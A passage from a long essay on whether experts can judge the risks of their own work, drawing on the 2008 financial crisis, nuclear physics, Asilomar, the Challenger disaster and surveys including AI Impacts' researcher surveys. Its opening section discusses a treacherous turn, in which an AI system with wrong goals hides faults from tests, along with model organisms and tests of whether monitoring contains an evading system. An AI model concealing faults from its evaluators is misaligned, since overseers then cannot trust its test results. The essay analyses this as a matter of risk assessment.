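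The method breaks down if a system can conceal a fault from the tests. The standard example is what safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which a system with the wrong goals behaves well until it can achieve them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is like this, and the system passes every test. If the tests would expose half of such systems and never fail a sound one, the chance falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. If the tests would expose none of them, the chance stays at 10%, however many tests the developer runs. How much a pass should reassure the developer therefore depends on how well the tests detect concealment, which a long record of fixing visible faults doesn't show.

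This experience still has some value. An engineer who has watched dozens of systems exploit their objectives has learned that objectives leave gaps and that clever systems find them, which some critics of AI risk have apparently not learned. She also has tools, such as interpretability, that might one day expose a fault that doesn't show in a system's behaviour, but she lacks practice at discovering that a system has fooled her.

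She could get that practice if the faults that AI systems concealed were minor at first. Christiano said that he would take the risk more seriously if an AI system carried out a treacherous turn that was not catastrophic. Some serious faults do become known without causing a catastrophe, as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did, and if AI systems get better at concealment gradually, developers will catch clumsy attempts before they face skilled ones. Shah's optimism depends on this gradual improvement. When asked to suppose that capability arrives in a sudden leap, he put the chance of doom at 70%, but stressed how confused he was about such a world.

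Developers can create the small cases deliberately, by building systems with hidden faults, which researchers call model organisms, and seeing whether their colleagues can find the faults. They can also test whether monitoring would contain a system that was trying to evade it. This work would give machine-learning researchers relevant experience, and nothing in their training prevents them from doing it. But only 48 papers at the three conferences in the LessWrong count from 2019 to 2026, fewer than one in a thousand, were about model organisms, control, or scheming and deception.

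## Is the comparison with financiers before the 2008 crisis a good one?

Before 2008, many people in finance were very good at making money but did not foresee that their market would fail. Traders make money mostly by judging which assets are cheap while the market keeps working, and they can have brilliant careers without ever judging whether it will keep working, which is what foreseeing a crisis requires. People who doubt that AI builders are authorities on risk can argue that machine-learning researchers are in the same position, because skill at raising a system's score on a given objective is no evidence that they would notice if the whole enterprise were heading for disaster.

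The comparison supports the critics only if financiers failed to see the crisis coming, rather than saw it and carried on for the bonuses. Whatever caused that failure would also have to be present in AI research.

### How pooled mortgages spread losses

The crisis began with American mortgages. A bank that keeps the mortgages it makes bears the loss when a borrower stops paying. In securitisation, banks instead sell large numbers of mortgages into a pool, and investors buy claims on the borrowers' payments. The claims are divided into layers, called tranches, which absorb losses in order.

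In an invented example, a pool holds 100 mortgages of $100,000 each, $10 million in all, and each default loses half the value of the loan. The bottom tranche absorbs the first $500,000 of losses, the middle tranche the next $1.5 million, and the top tranche anything beyond that. If 10 borrowers default, the pool loses $500,000, which wipes out the bottom tranche but doesn't touch the other two. The top tranche loses money only if more than 40 borrowers default. If each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, that practically never happens, so the top tranche looks almost as safe as cash.

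But a nationwide fall in house prices puts many borrowers in trouble at once. If 60 of them default, the pool loses $3 million, and $1 million of that falls on the top tranche. Pooling protects investors mainly when borrowers default for unrelated reasons. Economists use the term systemic risk for the danger that a whole system fails even though each part looks sound to the people running it.

The banks had also kept more of the risk than it seemed. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, pointed out that they typically kept the bottom tranche. They also promised emergency credit to companies whose usual lenders might stop lending, so in a crisis they would have to lend just as they were taking losses themselves.

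### A trader's good decade

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), illustrated how pay could encourage hidden risks by describing an investment manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default. The manager collects premiums year after year and appears to beat his competitors without taking any risk, until the borrower defaults and he has to pay.

Suppose a trader's position has a 98% chance of gaining 10 each year and a 2% chance of losing 1,000. Its average result is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or −10.2 a year, so no investor should want it. The trader receives 10% of each year's gain and never has to pay any of it back. He makes 1 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, so he earns an average of 0.98 a year. He has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of getting through ten years without a crash. The chance of a crash passes 50% only after 35 years, when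 he has probably retired.

The threat of having to return his bonuses after a crash would probably not deter him. After ten good years he has 10 to lose, and one more year offers a 98% chance of gaining 1 and a 2% chance of losing 10, an average gain of 0.78. The possible loss would outweigh the next bonus only once he had more than 49 years of bonuses at stake. Rajan suggested requiring managers to invest perhaps 10% of their pay in the assets they managed, and to leave it there until a year after they quit. He admitted that this would not fully solve the problem, since the managers of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998, had owned large stakes in it.

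The trader's results also mislead him. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to hold this position or a sound one that gains 10 every year. Ten good years should raise his confidence that his position is sound from 50% to only 55%, because the dangerous position would usually have produced the same results. He will probably feel much surer than that, because he has had a decade of what looks like the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary for skilled intuition, and all of it has been favorable.

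A trader who understands the danger and one who doesn't will therefore behave much the same at work. To tell them apart, we need to know what they did with their own money.

### What insiders did with their own homes

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, examined the home purchases of 400 mid-level managers in the securitisation business. They took the managers from the list of people registered for the industry's largest conference in early 2006. Most worked for banks, funds and mortgage lenders, and their work included pricing and trading pooled mortgages. They compared the managers with 400 financial analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. They used public records to trace the homes each group bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

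A home is a large part of most people's wealth, and overpaying for one doesn't earn them a bonus. A manager who expected a crash had good reason to sell a second home, or at least to put off buying another. Cheng and his colleagues counted purchases of second homes together with moves to more expensive homes. They left out first homes, which people often buy because they have reached a certain age. The table gives the rates per 100 homeowners during the bubble.

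| | Securitisation managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes and upgrades, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Second homes and upgrades, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Second homes and upgrades, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

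The managers bought more than either comparison group in all three years, and they were no quicker to sell. After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, the gap with the analysts in 2005 was about 7 purchases per 100 homeowners, too large to attribute to chance. The gaps in the other two years were smaller and could have been due to chance, as could the gap with the lawyers in 2005.

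Other details make it harder to believe that the managers knew. Los Angeles had a much bigger boom and crash than New York, yet in 2004 and 2005 the managers' eagerness to buy homes, compared with the analysts', was stronger in Southern California than around New York. The Californian comparison involved only 52 people, though. Over the whole period, the managers' homes earned a return 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts' homes, and more than half of that gap came from the timing and location of their trades.

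People who issued and sold the mortgage securities did 6 percentage points worse when trading their own homes than people who bought the securities as investors, even though the sellers should have been the most likely to know that the mortgages were bad.

The managers may have bought homes because they were getting richer, but they seem to have expected their higher incomes to last. Among those who bought, average recorded income rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. People who thought the boom was temporary should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, yet the average ratio of price to income rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4. The income data are rough, but the managers' later sales suggest the same thing. They were quicker than the others to sell their bubble-era homes in 2007 and 2008, often after losing their jobs.

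Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise "somewhat flimsy" because some people who were pessimistic about housing bought homes anyway. A single purchase does prove very little about what the buyer believed, which is why the comparison groups matter. Some pessimists buy homes for the space or the schools, but that doesn't explain why the managers bought more second homes than the analysts.

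A better objection is that the records do not show the managers' other investments. Some may have bet against housing elsewhere, although Cheng and colleagues argue that this was difficult and expensive. The study also concerns the average mid-level manager, so it can't rule out that some individuals, or their bosses, knew a housing crash was coming.

Even with these limits, the evidence suggests that the financiers were mistaken more than knowingly reckless. People who expected a crash and kept selling mortgages for the bonuses would presumably have protected their own families. Cheng and his colleagues mention anecdotes collected by the writer Michael Lewis about prominent traders who did not believe that house prices could fall nationwide at once. That belief would make the top tranche look safe and a second home look like a good investment.

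The study doesn't show that bonuses were harmless. Someone whose income depends on rising house prices has a motive to believe they will rise, and would make the same purchases whether that belief came from honest error or motivated denial. Cheng thought it worth asking whether bankers "got caught up in the hype of the bubble" (quoted in Tuck School of Business, *What the Bankers Knew*).

The managers had their own homes at stake and still got it wrong. This weakens the common-sense reassurance that AI researchers would not build something dangerous when they and their children would be among the victims. The reassurance is a fair reply to anyone who accuses researchers of knowingly risking other people's lives. But having something to lose only gives people a reason to look for a danger, and they may look in the wrong place or not at all.

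People who worked with property but not with mortgage securities may have judged the housing market better. In a preliminary draft of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers did. The published version used lawyers from outside property law instead, so this is only weak evidence. It fits the idea that knowing how to price a pool of mortgages differs from knowing the housing market the pool depends on.

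### Rajan's warning and the experts who rejected it

Rajan gave his speech on 27 August 2005 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where central bankers had gathered to discuss the legacy of Alan Greenspan, the outgoing chairman of the US Federal Reserve. He contrasted the investment managers of the day with the bank managers of the 1950s. The bank managers were extremely cautious because they earned fixed salaries and feared that depositors would withdraw their money at any sign of incompetence. The investment managers' pay rose steeply after good results, fell only mildly after bad ones, and depended on how they did against competitors.

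Rajan expected such managers to take rare, severe risks that their regular reports would not reveal. He also expected them to copy one another, since a manager who loses money along with everyone else can blame the crash and find another job. During a boom, each tendency would make the other worse. He concluded that the changes in finance might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". He described how a crisis could happen and named high house prices as one concern, but he gave no date and said that markets were in extremely healthy shape at the time.

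Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the official reply in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He argued that firms' efforts to protect themselves, which Greenspan had called "private regulation", were generally quite effective. He said most managers worked for institutions that planned to last, so chasing quick gains and endangering their reputations was not in their interest. He expected their employers to insist on sensible pay. He also pointed out that growth and inflation had become much steadier over the previous twenty years, and that the financial system had come through the large losses of 2001 to 2003 without cutting off credit.

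These arguments had some merit. Kohn noted that Japan, which had kept the older style of banking, had suffered worse systemic strains than any other industrial economy in the previous fifteen years. But twenty calm years are weak evidence against a rare disaster, because the trader's position has a 67% chance of going twenty years without a crash. Rajan had already made this point in his speech, and added that a shock to share prices might test the system much less than a shock to credit.

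Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided" (Kansas City Fed, 2005). Both he and Kohn said they had learned a great deal about the subject from Greenspan. Some of this was no doubt politeness at an event held in Greenspan's honour, but it also illustrates Goldman's warning about counting experts. A listener who counted Summers and Kohn as two separate critics of Rajan would have been counting Greenspan's view at least partly twice.

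All three men were economists, and systemic risk was part of their subject, so Rajan's success is poor evidence that specialists in a risk see it coming. An outsider who decided to trust the specialists in 2005 would still have had to choose between them.

### Why economists didn't do better

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed that the credit crunch was coming. The British Academy brought together more than thirty economists, officials, bankers and others to discuss her question. Besley and Hennessy (2009) then wrote to her, in *The Global Financial Crisis*, that many people had foreseen a crisis but nobody had foreseen its exact form, its timing and its severity. The Bank of England, among others, had repeatedly warned that markets were underestimating risk.

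In their letter, Besley and Hennessy blamed a failure of "collective imagination", in which people did not consider how risks combined. One large British bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but risk calculations mostly covered separate parts of a bank's business. Everyone "seemed to be doing their own job properly", and by the usual measures they often did it well. The models they used were good at predicting small, short-term risks, but few of the models could predict what would happen in a collapse.

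A rival letter, the Progressive Economics Forum's *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009), blamed the economics profession for becoming arrogant, narrow and closed-minded. Krueger makes a similar argument about machine learning.

Economists had been missing downturns for years. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with results in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. There were 153 recessions in that time, defined as years in which output fell. The average private forecast had predicted only 5 of them by April of the year before, and it still missed 35 by October of the recession year. The IMF's forecasts were almost identical.

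In their figures, private forecasters predicted growth for the following year 1,293 times, and a recession came anyway in 11.4% of those cases. The rate across all 1,306 cases was 11.7%, so a forecast of growth hardly changed the odds. Somebody who had said "no recession" every time would have been right 1,153 times, three more than the forecasters, although they were trying to predict the size of growth, not just whether there would be a recession. When they did predict a recession, it came in 5 cases out of 13, more than three times the usual rate, so their warnings deserved attention.

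An and his colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack the information to predict a recession, or may fear that a false alarm would hurt them more than a correct warning would help them. Forecasters were about as slow to recognise booms, which is some evidence that they lack information, since predicting a boom isn't unpopular.

Later accounts don't show much improvement. BNN Bloomberg (2019) quotes economist Andrew Brigden as saying that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead. Economists at BNP Paribas, a French bank, have since cited the 2018 results and explained them by saying that the usual relationships between spending and its causes become less predictable in a recession, so the patterns forecasters have learned stop working when people most need them.

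If traders' failure to see the danger is a reason to doubt people who build AI, economists' failure to see it is also a reason to doubt AI safety researchers. But AI safety researchers may err in the opposite direction from economists. Economists forecasting a year ahead predicted a recession in only 8 of the 1,153 years without one. AI safety researchers are warning of danger, and nobody can check how often such warnings are false.

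Mercatus Center's *AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI* compares AI experts with public-health experts in the Covid-19 pandemic. It argues that America kept its schools closed far too long because public-health officials learn to put safety above everything else. People who work on a danger all day may give it too much weight, just as people who work on profits may give it too little.

### Where finance and AI differ

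Economic crises recur. *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, by Ahir and Loungani, counted nearly 50 countries in recession in 2009 and another 15 that fell into one in 2012. Economists can study past cases, test theories on them and learn how often their forecasts fail. AI catastrophe has no such record, so machine-learning researchers have a better excuse than financiers did for failing to foresee one. The people who predict it also have less past evidence to cite than Rajan, who could point to the crises of 1987 and 1998. The case for long-run AI risk depends much more on argument and small experiments.

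Finance also had regulators. A trader in 2005 could reasonably say that watching over the whole system was somebody else's job, since central banks employed many people to do it. AI has no supervisors with comparable experience, so risks that researchers leave to the authorities may go unexamined. But Kohn's speech shows that regulators can make things worse if they and the firms rely on each other. He trusted firms to control their own risks, and people inside those firms may well have assumed that the Federal Reserve would notice anything serious. Besley and Hennessy add that no single authority had power over all the connected problems.

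The largest difference is that a typical trader works in a market that others created, while AI researchers may be building the cause of the disaster themselves. This is partly an advantage, because if a system's goals go wrong, the fault will lie in something the researchers designed and trained, and which they can examine and experiment on. A currency trader cannot do the same with the world economy. But researchers also have a stronger motive for denial, because a trader who foresees a crash can profit from it, whereas a researcher who concludes that her work is dangerous may have to give it up.

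Securitisation managers are a closer match than traders in general because, like machine-learning researchers, they were building the product whose risks were in question. They knew a great deal about how each mortgage pool worked, but they misjudged the housing market, and their knowledge of the product did little to help them judge it. Similarly, machine-learning skill is most useful for judging a system's goals and least useful for judging escalation.

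Critics also chose the crisis as an example because the experts turned out to be wrong. Outsiders must often have predicted disasters that insiders dismissed and that never happened, but people seldom write about those cases. We therefore can't use the comparison to estimate how often confident insiders are mistaken, and it gives no reason to raise anyone's estimate of long-run AI risk. It does show that a group of intelligent, successful people with better information than the public, and with their own money at stake, can miss a disaster in their own industry.

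Neither success at the ordinary task nor a job title with "risk" in it is therefore enough to show that someone can judge the risks. In 2005 it would have been more useful to ask Rajan and Kohn what evidence would change their minds. Rajan's argument depended on how firms paid their managers, which someone could have investigated at the time. Kohn relied heavily on a record of calm that would have looked much the same if Rajan was right. An AI researcher who points to years of useful systems and no catastrophe is relying on the same kind of evidence as Kohn.

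## How have experts in other fields judged the dangers of their own work?

The bankers of 2005 worried too little about what they were building. Some experts in other fields have made the same mistake, some have worried more than turned out to be necessary, and others have investigated a terrifying possibility and ruled it out.

### Physicists and the chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, knew as much about it as anyone alive when he spoke in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to a report in Nature, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he reviewed 25 years of work on turning one element into another and warned that hopes of getting power from the process were "the merest moonshine".

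Rutherford had good reason for his view, and he was right about the method that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described at the same meeting. They had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. A direct hit released energy, but nearly all the protons missed, so the machine used far more energy than it produced.

He was wrong to dismiss methods that nobody had thought of yet. In The Times's version of his speech, as quoted by Today in Science History, he also said that physicists hoped to get "some idea of what these atoms are" over the next few years. He was ruling out a use for something that, by his own account, physicists barely understood.

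Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper. He later recalled that experts who declared things impossible had always irritated him. Rutherford had predicted that the neutron, discovered the year before, would be a powerful research tool, and Szilard saw that it might also release energy from atoms. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, those two could enter other atoms and release four, and so on. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934, but he did not know which element would sustain one. Uranium became a candidate only after experiments in Berlin in December 1938 showed that its nucleus could split.

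Rutherford, the leading expert in his field, may not have fully believed his own public dismissal of atomic energy. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject in case it ever mattered for defence.

Enrico Fermi was more careful than Rutherford. Early in 1939, Szilard wanted him to take the chain reaction seriously, and their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he thought. Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when Rabi pressed him for a number, said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard recalled that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for it.

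Szilard told this story after events had proved him right, so he may have made the disagreement sound starker than it was. Fermi's 10% could also have been a sensible estimate, since things with a 10% chance do happen. The two physicists disagreed mainly about how to respond to such a chance, and skill in physics could not settle that. Fermi did go on to investigate the possibility. Within months, experiments at Columbia University, some of them his, showed that splitting uranium released neutrons, and in 1942 he led the team that built the first reactor.

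### Would a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, while planning the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that its heat would ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it as radiation, the fire would spread around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

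The builders had reason to want a reassuring answer, since they were at war and feared a German bomb. But they could reduce the question to a comparison between the rates of energy gain and loss, and they knew enough physics to put limits on both. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the most dangerous plausible value, assuming, for example, that nitrogen nuclei reacted far more readily than anyone had reason to expect. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air grew hotter, but three of the project's scientists concluded in a 1946 report, quoted by Inside Science, that only bombs much larger than those under consideration could reach such temperatures.

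The Physics Forums user undefined314 quotes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theorists, said the work had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible" and settled the question. The more cautious 1946 report called it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but also said that its argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment, and that further work was highly desirable.

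Experts have reason to be modest about their calculations, because even skilled people can leave out something that matters. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, largely because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute very little, an error that perfect arithmetic would not have corrected. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

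### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

Molecular biologists warned about the dangers of their own work in the 1970s, as some staff of AI companies do now. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. In 1971 another researcher, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

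In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried most about experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or insert DNA from animal viruses into them. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed riskier, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. One precaution was to use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for its grant-holders in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

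These scientists wanted to do the experiments they were asking one another to postpone, which makes their warning more credible. But they also had an interest in writing the rules before legislators did, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

They knew how to move genes between organisms, but judging whether an altered bacterium could colonise a gut and spread from person to person required expertise in infectious disease. Specialists in that field met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and agreed that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic germ. Other researchers then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

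No known epidemic has come from this kind of work, and James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. But the harmless outcome doesn't prove that the pause was a mistake. Nobody had done the mouse experiment in 1974, and the first pause delayed some research by about seven months. If there was even a small chance of an epidemic, that was a reasonable delay to accept while scientists studied the risk.

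### Four estimates for one engine

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a joint of one of its solid-fuel rockets had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

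NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The engineers were much closer. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. If the engineers' estimate were right, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights would be 39%. If the managers' estimate were right, it would be less than one in a million.

The figures for the shuttle's main engines are harder to fit to the common story of honest engineers and deluded managers.

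| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at its Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA's engineers put the risk of a space shuttle main engine failing more than 30 times higher than the engines' builders did. Feynman agreed more with NASA's engineers. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is at least one surprise per 500 engine flights.

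But no main engine ever destroyed a shuttle. If the risk had been 1.5 in 100, as the independent engineer estimated, the chance of flying 135 missions without such a failure would have been only 13%. At 1 in 300 it would have been 64%, and at 1 in 10,000 about 99%. NASA improved the engines after 1986, so this record is not a fair test of the ones Feynman studied. Still, it gives no reason to assume that the most independent or most worried judge was the most accurate.

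The managers' reasoning about the seals was clearly bad. Gas had partly burned through seals on earlier flights, and because those flights returned safely, officials concluded that the damage was acceptable. In one case the burn had reached a third of the depth at which an experiment had shown a seal would fail, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to burn at all, so any burning showed that the design had failed. Twenty-four successful flights were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight would manage that 79% of the time. The damage to the seals was better evidence of the risk than the number of successful flights, but NASA's managers found it reassuring.

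Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers had exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect their funding or sincerely believed their figure. Some of the engineers who knew the seals best had understood the danger. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

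Feynman thought much better of the shuttle's software. After the programmers had tested their own code, a separate group tested it again, as a suspicious customer would. It had found only about six errors in the history of the programme, and each led to a careful study of how it had arisen. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests, which they thought unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

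### What surveys of scientists found

Individual cases can't show whether specialists generally play down the dangers of their own field, but there is broader evidence on nuclear waste. In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Regardless of field, scientists in universities or in state and local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants.

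This result roughly fits the idea that people trust technologies close to their own work, but it has other possible explanations. The life scientists saw more environmental risk in general, so they may have been more cautious on every question. They may also have known more about how radiation affects the body. People who are relaxed about nuclear power may also be more willing to work at a federal laboratory, in which case the job did not change their minds.

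An earlier report, *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, appears to cover the same group of scientists. The researchers wrote to 1,513 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large nuclear facilities, and about two-thirds replied. The researchers also put the same questions to other groups. The table shows the percentage of each group who saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk.

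| | Scientists | Legislators | Business people | General public | Sierra Club members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,011 | 98 | 821 | 1,098 | 947 |
| Producing nuclear energy | 26% | 28% | 29% | 52% | 69% |
| Storing waste temporarily | 31% | 36% | 36% | 59% | 67% |
| Transporting waste | 28% | 27% | 37% | 65% | 71% |
| Storing waste permanently | 25% | 27% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

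The scientists were about half as likely as the public to see serious risk. State legislators gave almost the same answers as the scientists, although most legislators presumably knew far less about radiation, so a relaxed view of the risk isn't itself a sign of expertise. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons and waste, paid for the survey, though that would not easily explain the differences between groups.

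Another study of scientists in the two states, *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, found that men saw substantially less nuclear risk than women did. This gap was in addition to the one between fields, and differences in scientific training did not explain it. Some of the disagreement among scientists therefore has little to do with what they know. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that values affect scientists' views of risk as well as the public's, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise.

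Experts can also see more danger in their field than the public does. In *The perception gap*, Slovic (2012) reported that most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but rate medical X-rays and natural radon gas as more risky.

None of these surveys can show which group was right, because they compared opinions with each other, not with actual harm. The effect of very small doses of radiation is easier to test. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) reports a survey of 872 scientists at four national laboratories and 865 scientifically trained members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often criticised nuclear safety. It asked whether they thought such doses did little harm below some threshold. Among the laboratory scientists, 70% chose the threshold view, compared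 with 48% of the Union's members. In 2005 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the evidence had grown stronger for a different view, that risk is proportional to dose, with no threshold. The question was about biology, but 86% of the laboratory scientists were engineers or physical scientists.

Barke and colleagues then asked which assumption regulators should use. Of those who gave a definite answer, 53% of the laboratory scientists and 50% of the advocacy group's members chose a more cautious assumption than the one they thought most likely to be true. Fewer than 1% of either group chose a less cautious one. A scientist who calls a risk unlikely may therefore still favor precautions, so anyone seeking scientists' advice should ask both how likely the risk is and what regulators should assume.

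### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how engineers, officials and critics judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that the most certain people are those who rely on the knowledge without producing it, such as the managers of a missile programme, because they see only the finished figures. The people who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain, because they have seen the awkward test results and know which assumptions went into the figures. Outsiders who distrust the programme or favour a rival technology are the most uncertain of all. MacKenzie therefore called it an oversimplification to say that people trust a technology more the closer they are to it. The trough in the title is the dip in the middle of the line when uncertainty is plotted against distance from the work.

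NASA's managers fit this pattern well, but Rocketdyne's engineers do not, because they produced the knowledge about their own engine and were still very confident. MacKenzie presented the curve as a schematic summary of several pieces of research, without measured values, so it is more useful for raising questions than for predicting how certain a given person will be.

In AI, the certainty trough suggests that it matters whether someone produced the evidence they rely on. A machine-learning researcher who trains a model and watches it misbehave has produced the evidence herself. When she reads that a colleague's model passed a safety test, she is using someone else's evidence, and she may trust the result more than the colleague who ran the test does.

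### Which habits went with good judgement

Like the 2008 crisis, these cases are famous because they were dramatic, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts misjudge their own work. The record of judgements about extinction risks is also skewed, because if the physicists had been wrong about igniting the atmosphere, nobody would be left to cite them. Any history of such judgements can include only those that did not end in extinction.

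Physicists could answer the ignition question because they could write down the possible energy gains and losses, assume the worst about each, and let colleagues check the result. Castle Bravo shows that this method works only if the calculation includes every process that matters. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for the goals of an advanced AI system, because researchers haven't agreed on which quantities to put limits on.

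Experts' judgement also did more for safety when the people responsible for the schedule could not overrule it. The shuttle's software testers worked independently of those people and found faults that it was their job to look for. Thiokol's engineers also saw the danger, but their managers could overrule them.

Berg and his colleagues paused before they knew whether the danger was real, which gave other specialists time to investigate it. Such a pause depends on competitors joining in. In 1939 Szilard asked physicists outside Germany to stop publishing results on neutrons from uranium, to avoid helping Germany build a bomb. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its results, and the attempt failed.

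## What do machine-learning researchers say about long-run risk?

In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed 352 AI researchers about machines that could outperform people at every task. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example, so at least half of them gave 5% or more. In 2018, Etzioni said that fear of superintelligence was a fringe argument among AI scientists. A person can give a disaster a 5% chance without accepting any particular argument for it, but most people would not call that a fringe worry.

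AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, ran the survey again in 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. Many claims about what "AI researchers" believe come from one of these four surveys.

### Whom AI Impacts asked, and what

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading venues to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, which brought the number of invitations to around 20,000. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025 to answer critics, the 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents receive about $50.

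Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, has reported the details of the 2024 survey. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The same number appears in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. (That page also calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because AI Impacts' own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.)

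| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 figure in the extinction column comes from the question about "extremely bad" outcomes. Since 2022 AI Impacts has also asked respondents what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The other figures in that column are answers to this general question. A second version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, added in 2023, limits the general question to the next 100 years. Each respondent sees one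 version, chosen at random.

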